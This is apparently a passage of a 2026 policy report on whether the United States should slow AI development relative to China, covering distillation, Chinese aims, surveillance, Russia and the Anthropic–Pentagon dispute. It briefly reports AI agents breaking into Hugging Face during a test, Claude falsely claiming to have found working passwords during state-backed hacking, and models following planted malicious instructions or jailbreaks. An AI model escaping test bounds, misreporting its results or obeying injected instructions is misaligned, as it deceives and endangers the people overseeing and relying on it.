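For the first few months of the delay, Chinese laboratories would keep learning from models that were already public while the Americans released nothing new, so China would appear to have almost caught up. The Chinese laboratories would fall back only later, when they ran short of new models to study. A president who ordered the delay would have to defend it through half a year of alarming headlines.

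Chinese laboratories can make progress by themselves. If following is worth six and a half months to them, as the Institute for Progress estimates for distillation alone, the result is almost the same as in the table. If it is worth only two months, China would settle about nine months behind the models inside American laboratories and three months behind those on sale. If it is worth nothing, those gaps would be seven months and one month.

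The American laboratories keep building in all of these cases, so their lead over China does not shrink. But they would lose customers and revenue, and might eventually be able to afford fewer chips. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

The delay does less for safety for the same reason. It would give testers more time before the public could misuse a model, but it would not slow the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a later release date would not have prevented that. The companies' staff would also have exclusive access to the strongest models for longer, which is one of the conditions that worry Davidson and colleagues.

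### What would happen if they trained less

Limits on training would slow progress at the frontier and reduce the United States' lead. ChinaTalk argues that the lead would shrink less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. By the institute's conversion, the lead they could expect from computing power would shrink from 13 months to a little under ten.

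If American laboratories cut their computing power to a quarter of its present level, they could expect a lead of about six and a half months, which is as much time as the institute thinks China gains from distillation. China might then catch up, although it would have less to copy as it got closer.

Copying can't take a follower past the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models partly because he thought distillation would make it hard to overtake those companies. But Ho also argues that a laboratory that has caught up by copying is better placed to pull ahead with a discovery of its own.

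A complete American halt would therefore be much riskier than a limit. On the same estimates, Chinese laboratories would catch up with the last American model after about seven months. With nothing better to copy, they might not surpass it until the thirteenth or fourteenth month. The United States would probably still be ahead after a six-month halt, but probably not after a two-year one unless China stopped too.

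These calculations rely on the past relationship between computing power and progress, which could break down if AI takes over AI research. If the United States forbade its laboratories to automate their research and China did not, a Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips might still begin to improve its models much faster than before. The estimates may also overstate China's computing power, because they predate the November rule and count rented computing power that China may now lose. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks instead what the gap would be during a slowdown. It gives particular attention to distillation because, in its view, American companies could do more to prevent it.

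Many safety rules would not slow training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main demands of recent American proposals, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can help build biological weapons. It describes them as relatively cheap. A company could meet them without giving up much computing power.

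### Whether every month counts

The evidence on distillation suggests that Chinese laboratories would advance more slowly if American ones slowed down, although it is too thin to show by how much. If so, China would gain less than a month for each month that the United States lost, not the full month that Sacks's remark implies.

Sacks's record is hard to reconcile with that remark. As Trump's adviser, he pushed to loosen restrictions on NVIDIA's sales abroad, which would have given foreign customers more computing power. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. A government that thought every month mattered would first close the routes through which China gets American chips.

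Still, a month would matter much more during an intelligence explosion, so an American government would have good reason not to waste it. The government would also have more reason to use some of its lead to make sure it could control the result.

Wang's account of China's strengths gives a better reason to worry about a long slowdown. Since 2020, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States. It has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang used to think China would win in the long run because of these advantages if it solved its chip shortage. He has changed his mind over the past year, because the gap in computing power keeps widening and because Chinese entrepreneurs must work in a weak economy under a government that can ruin them.

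China's power stations would hardly matter in an American slowdown of six months or a year, because electricity is little help to a laboratory without chips. But if the slowdown lasted a decade, Chinese factories might learn to make competitive chips, and China would already have the electricity to run them.

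## What China or Russia would do with the lead

How much a Chinese lead should worry people outside China depends on whether the Chinese government wants to dominate other countries through AI, how it uses AI now, and what it would do differently if it were ahead. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another, most commonly when they cite Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. The government's actions there show how it will treat its own citizens, but they don't show that it wants to rule other countries.

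### Where the story of a race came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He objects that Americans attribute this ambition to China without good evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him, however, as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

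He and three colleagues also traced how companies have used the story in Washington. One of the four summarises their work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, with examples like these:

- In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official decided that this was a sales pitch.
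- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was there to answer for the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.
- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which claimed that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the White House's AI plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

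Companies also use the same race to argue for opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over selling chips to China.

This is a good reason to distrust what AI companies say about China, but it isn't evidence about China itself, because companies can profit from a threat that is real. The article has some credibility because it is awkward for Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded work at CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the organisations that shaped President Biden's China policy.

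### What Chinese officials and laboratories want

In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but most of its plans since then have been about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy, dates from August 2025 and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general artificial intelligence, but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it.

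China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may not mean human-level machines. Rapley suggests that the United States is running a sprint and China a marathon.

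This strategy suits a country with a vast manufacturing industry, an ageing population and too few chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. Her explanation suggests that if China solved its chip shortage, it would lose one of its main reasons for not racing.

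Some Chinese executives already talk about AGI much as American ones do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was a lack of chips rather than money. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI his company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had called for attention to AGI in April 2023, using the same ambiguous term.

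The resources China puts into AGI are better evidence of its aims than speeches are. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer reports that Beijing is making no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

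Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with seeking a monopoly. They have commercial reasons for this. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions publicity, investors and a chip shortage that makes it hard to serve customers. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, open models also create demand for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries.

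The openness may not last. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported new Chinese export controls on AI, but added that they did not mean the end of open models. A government that had decided to race would probably tighten such controls, take charge of the country's chips and stop its scientists from publishing.

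For now, China seems to be trying to get as much wealth and strength from AI as it can, without a crash programme to build superintelligence. It could start one quickly, and fear of the United States might persuade it to. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

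### What the army is preparing for

The People's Liberation Army plans to use AI throughout a war, from finding targets to advising commanders and steering weapons. Its term for this is translated as "intelligentisation". Xi told the Party congress in October 2017 to speed it up, and a 2019 government white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Some officers have written about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow.

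Anthropic says that Chinese strategists see intelligentisation as their chance to catch up with the American armed forces and then surpass them, and that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In 2021, researchers at CSET found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. The army was mostly buying practical tools, such as software for drones, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would break down.

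These purchases show an army preparing to fight a modern enemy, most likely the United States. American forces are doing the same and used AI to help choose targets in Iran. Neither army's preparations amount to a plan to rule the world. But China could use better drones and targeting against a neighbour without superintelligence, or even a lead in AI.

### Surveillance at home

The best-known use of AI for repression is in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained perhaps a million people, mostly Uyghurs, since 2017. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by police there. The app connected to a central system that gathered data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flagged people for officials to investigate. It could flag someone for using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours or giving up a smartphone. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded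 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing says it was fighting terrorism and that the camps were training centres.

Xinjiang shows that a government can use AI this way, but not how well it works. In *AI-tocracy* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure its effectiveness across China. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

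The economists used the weather to test whether protests lead the police to buy more cameras and software. Simply comparing cities would have misled them, because a fast-growing city might have more protests and also buy more cameras without one causing the other. The weather affects how likely people are to protest, but it has no obvious direct effect on whether the police order software. If purchases rise after weather that brings people onto the streets, the protests are the likely reason.

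Beraja and his colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition and sharper cameras after unrest. They also found that weather favourable to protest led to fewer protests in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both the police and private customers, and became more likely to export.

The finding about later protest is the least certain. The economists could not observe protests that people had decided against, so they inferred the effect from how strongly unrest responded to the weather. Their records also depend on news coverage. If officials who bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was.

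The result about companies counts against the view that dictatorships will fall behind because they stifle new ideas. In this industry, spending on repression funded innovation. But this all happened while American companies led in AI, and the technology was far simpler than today's frontier models.

### Surveillance, models and hacking abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, another 2023 paper by the same four economists, covers 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI to customers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology.

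Countries that bought Chinese surveillance systems tended to become less democratic. This doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline, since a ruler already planning a crackdown has a reason to buy them. The exports make China complicit in repression abroad, but the buyer's own police, not Beijing, gain control over the buyer's citizens.

Chinese language models could spread censorship less visibly, as Kahl fears, but the evidence is mixed. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the US government agency NIST, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. In a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have censored the model only where Chinese law required it.

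State hacking is more serious. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that hackers working for China had got into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States, and had kept access to some for at least five years. Many of the systems held little of value to spies, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

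In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded, although Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Outsiders could not check much of this, because Anthropic published few technical details. If the account is right, an American lead gives less protection than it appears to, because Chinese hackers can use American models without building their own.

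In the near term, a Chinese lead in AI would be most dangerous for Taiwan. A 2005 Chinese law provides for the use of force if peaceful unification becomes impossible. In 2023, CIA director William Burns said that Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, but stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Better AI could help China find American ships and submarines, shoot down missiles and cripple Taiwan's communications, which might persuade Xi that an invasion would succeed.

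This is evidence that Beijing aims to rule other people, by force if necessary, and its view that the 23 million people of Taiwan are Chinese is little comfort to them. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing wants to rule India or Brazil. It also supports a more limited policy than dominance, because to deter an invasion, the United States and Taiwan need only AI good enough to make one fail.

### How careful Chinese laboratories are

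Anthropic says that only three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and that none had released results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it doesn't explain how the 13 were chosen.

A count of published results is also a poor measure of how much testing goes on in private. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a state-affiliated institute released tests of 15 Chinese models in July 2025. The institute has found high risks in Chinese models but has left the names out of most of the results. This suggests that Chinese developers do less public testing than American ones, and that some of what they keep private is bad.

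The jailbreaking result, 94 per cent compliance for DeepSeek's R1-0528 against 8 per cent for American models, comes from the same NIST evaluation of September 2025 and is sound within its limits. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement accompanying the evaluation that "American AI dominates", so his department had an interest in the result.

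The figure is also out of date, and Chinese safeguards have since improved. In July 2026 the same government centre, CAISI, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a newer model from Zhipu. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack and did not mention a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

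CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. That is a fair test of what a criminal could do, because a criminal can also download the model and strip out any safeguards, but it is less fair as a test of how careful Zhipu is with its own customers. The release of powerful models that anyone can alter may be the larger problem. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and calls these systems a serious and growing threat to the United States.

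Officials in Beijing have paid increasing attention to these dangers. In 2025 the government acknowledged in its safety framework that people could misuse open models, though the Carnegie Endowment found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. China's main standards body has since set up a group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia reported that by September 2026 the AI regulator was warning about loss of control. But Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

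Nationality only partly explains why some AI companies take fewer safety precautions than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral as well as to China's DeepSeek. A shortage of chips may be another reason in China, since the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the tasks for which Chinese laboratories lack good chips. Export controls could therefore slow Chinese safety testing along with the laboratories' other work. On present evidence, a Chinese company that reached superintelligence first would probably have taken fewer precautions than Anthropic or OpenAI, but perhaps no fewer than xAI.

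### What would change if China led

A Chinese lead would probably change least inside China, where the Party can already watch and punish its critics. It would change more for China's neighbours. Beijing has territorial disputes with Taiwan, India, Japan and several countries around the South China Sea, and an advantage in weapons and hacking would make it easier to get its way in them.

For more distant countries, much of the effect might be commercial. A speaker on the Sinica Podcast said that China had hoped for 15 years to develop an alternative to American technology that would catch on abroad. Success would give Beijing a reason to keep its foreign customers happy, and also some power to threaten them. The White House hopes for much the same from its own exports.

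None of this shows whether China would try to dominate the world if it could. Governments that repress their own people do not always seek an empire. Myanmar's generals have ruled brutally for decades without trying to rule their neighbours. Freedom at home does not prevent conquest either. Britain gave the vote to most of its men in the 1880s while seizing much of Africa.

Repression at home still matters to foreigners, because a government without elections, a free press or independent courts has less to stop it from starting a war. It also suggests how the government would treat people who came under its power. China promised Hong Kong 50 years of autonomy from 1997, then imposed a security law in 2020 under which the authorities have jailed much of the opposition. China's conduct there and in Xinjiang is strong evidence that Chinese domination would be bad, though it does little to show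 that Beijing would seek it.

The Party's current plans for AI are a poor guide to what it would do with much greater power. If Sheehan is right that the Party judges technology by its usefulness, it treats AI like electricity because that is how AI has been most useful so far. If AI turned out to be a decisive weapon, the Party would use it as one for the same reason. So the fact that China isn't racing is a good reason for the United States not to start a race, but a weak reason to be relaxed about losing one.

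### Russia

In recent decades Russia has shown more willingness than China to conquer its neighbours, but it has very little chance of leading in AI. In 2024, seven years after Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, the British news company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI capacity, behind India and Brazil.

Russia cannot make advanced chips, and the United States and its allies have banned their sale to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Smugglers bring in some, but probably not enough to train a frontier model. Many of the people who might have built one have left the country. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, had left that year. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, sold its Russian business and kept a data-centre company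 abroad, which now rents computing power to Microsoft.

Some Russian companies have their own language models, such as Sberbank's GigaChat. Others save time by adapting Chinese ones. T-Bank, for example, built T-Pro on Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. Putin ordered closer cooperation with China on AI at the start of 2025. A country that can adapt a rival's or partner's model within months has little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars training its own.

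A country can build lethal autonomous weapons with foreign technology. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. It carried an NVIDIA processor in a small computer made in China. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds because it wants tighter sanctions, but the design is plausible. A cheap drone needs a small chip and plenty of battlefield footage, which Russia has, and does not need a frontier model.

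Russia also uses AI, including American models, for propaganda. In July 2024 the US Justice Department took action against 968 accounts on X that a Russian operation had created with the help of AI, many of them posing as Americans. Two months earlier, OpenAI had caught Russian groups using its models, but found that they had reached few real people.

People later worried that Russian websites were feeding false stories to chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated such stories in a third of its tests. A study in Harvard's Misinformation Review then found that this happened in only about 5 per cent of its tests, mostly on obscure subjects where few other sources were available. Russian propaganda has become cheaper to produce with AI, but there is little evidence that AI has made it more persuasive.

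An American lead over China would do little about any of this. Russia can get what it needs from open models, smuggled chips and stolen secrets, so tighter security and better defences would help more. A widening gap might make Russia more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and Russia, with thousands of warheads and no prospect of catching up in AI, could become one of them. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

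## Whether the United States would restrain itself

The case for a democratic lead depends on the leader being accountable. Advocates expect law, elections, courts, the press and allies to stop an American government from using powerful AI as a dictatorship would. In 2026, a dispute over one company's model tested several of these checks.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed much else, including offensive hacking. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, raised no security objection at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court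 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei worried that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, and said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who could rule these uses out.

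On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

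Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to finish. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". American forces also kept using Claude in the war against Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC.

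### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. The law in her case also required a risk of sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model it had already delivered. Lin held the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation unlawful, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim about the separation of powers, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

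The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

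The two laws define the risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, but it would shape the next version, which the Pentagon would eventually need. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding.

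Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, and thought it did not cover a company that openly enforced its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

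At the end of November, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling had ended the wider ban and boycott. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish replacing Claude on classified systems within weeks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

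### A company's refusal as a check

The government's best argument is that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Michael welcomed the September ruling as a way to keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a vital system. Critics of concentrated power should take this argument seriously. Davidson and colleagues fear that an AI executive could design an army's machines to serve his own wishes, and a government would be more exposed to that danger if it let suppliers decide how its weapons behaved.

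The facts only partly support the government. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines work and leaves does not take any decision away from elected officials. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

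The "elected officials" in this dispute also came only from the executive branch. Congress had not voted on either of Anthropic's limits. If it wrote both into law, the military would follow rules set by elected representatives, and Anthropic would have much less reason to write its own. The government's argument therefore supports legislation much better than it supports letting the executive decide alone.

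Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public and kept the company from having to supply something it thought dangerous, but it did not give the public a lasting safeguard. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The contract language OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by changing its own policy.

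By July, OpenAI was describing its limits more firmly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he is a competitor, and outsiders would need to see the full contracts to judge the safeguards.

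A company has more leverage when the government can't easily replace its product. In April, a few weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to use Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models in June and lifted the restrictions weeks later, after the two sides agreed on safeguards. But if a company got so far ahead that the government could never replace it, its refusals would become the unelected veto that Hegseth complained about.

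The punishment may also discourage future refusals. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former senior officials argue that no developer can promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as a reason to consider the company a greater risk.

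### What American law allows

Parnell was right that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal if it means searching their homes or reading their messages without a warrant, but the government can buy a great deal of information about them. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Brokers sell location data collected from phone apps, and several agencies have concluded that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in 2021 that it bought such data, and the National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use.

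In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for most of these purchases. The Senate never passed it.

Until recently, a shortage of staff limited what officials could do with the data. The East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of some 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million. An AI system could combine purchased location data, public posts and camera footage into a file on every adult without those employees. Each purchase might be lawful, even if the result would be what most people mean by mass surveillance. Anthropic wanted its contract to cover this gap.

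Foreign intelligence law leaves another gap. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI has searched the results for information about Americans. In an opinion released in 2023, the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI had improperly searched this data more than 278,000 times, including for information about people arrested at racial justice protests. The court found the abuse only after it had happened on a very large scale.

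No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under it, designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops and fields them. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though it has to tell Congress about changes.

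A contract that permits "all lawful uses" therefore restrains the military only as much as these rules do. The rules on weapons were written for machines with a narrow purpose and provide little guidance on a single general model that might help choose targets, plan a campaign and control drones.

### Two ratings of American democracy

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys several thousand experts about the countries they study. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The American score fell from about 0.75 to 0.57 in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, which covers 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem did not class the United States as a liberal democracy,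 though it still classed it as an electoral democracy.

Freedom House, an American organisation, gave the United States 81 points out of 100 in *Freedom in the World 2026*, down from 84 a year earlier and 94 in 2010. Its analysts and outside advisers give each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House still rates the United States "free", while China scores in single figures.

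Both indices rely on judgement, so experts who dislike a president may give the country a lower score. In a 2024 article in the journal *PS*, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide democratic decline. They suggested that raters might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage, since a leader can weaken courts and the press long before he rigs a vote. Critics have also accused Freedom House, which long depended on American government money, of favouring America's allies, but that bias would hardly explain a lower score for the United States.

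The two organisations agree that American democracy weakened in 2025, but V-Dem reports a much larger fall. This is partly because its index gives weight to limits on the executive, and it recorded an especially steep decline in Congress's willingness to use them. Those limits matter most for powerful AI, because a president who met little resistance from Congress could use it for years between elections, even if the elections were honest.

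The United States remains far more democratic than China on both scales, so the reason to prefer an American lead still holds. But the ratings weaken the assumption that any restraint the country shows today will last once it has much stronger AI.

### Who oversees the laboratories

By 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump had rejected AI guardrails. He wrote that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. But the case for a democratic lead relies on limits that hold even under a bad president.

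On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its commitments could expose a careless laboratory, but they would not restrain a president who wanted to misuse a carefully built model.

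The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit have the same limitation. They could notice hidden loyalties in a model, or executives using an unreleased system for their own ends, but would learn little about what an army did with the finished product. The companies could also stop admitting them. Federal testing is voluntary too. According to Broadband Breakfast, the National Security Agency runs tests under an executive order of June 2026, so a spy agency is in charge of examining models that it might want to use.

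State laws can bind companies. California's disclosure law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, a suit the company calls unfair. But Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. States also have little power over how the federal government itself uses AI.

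### The longer record of American power

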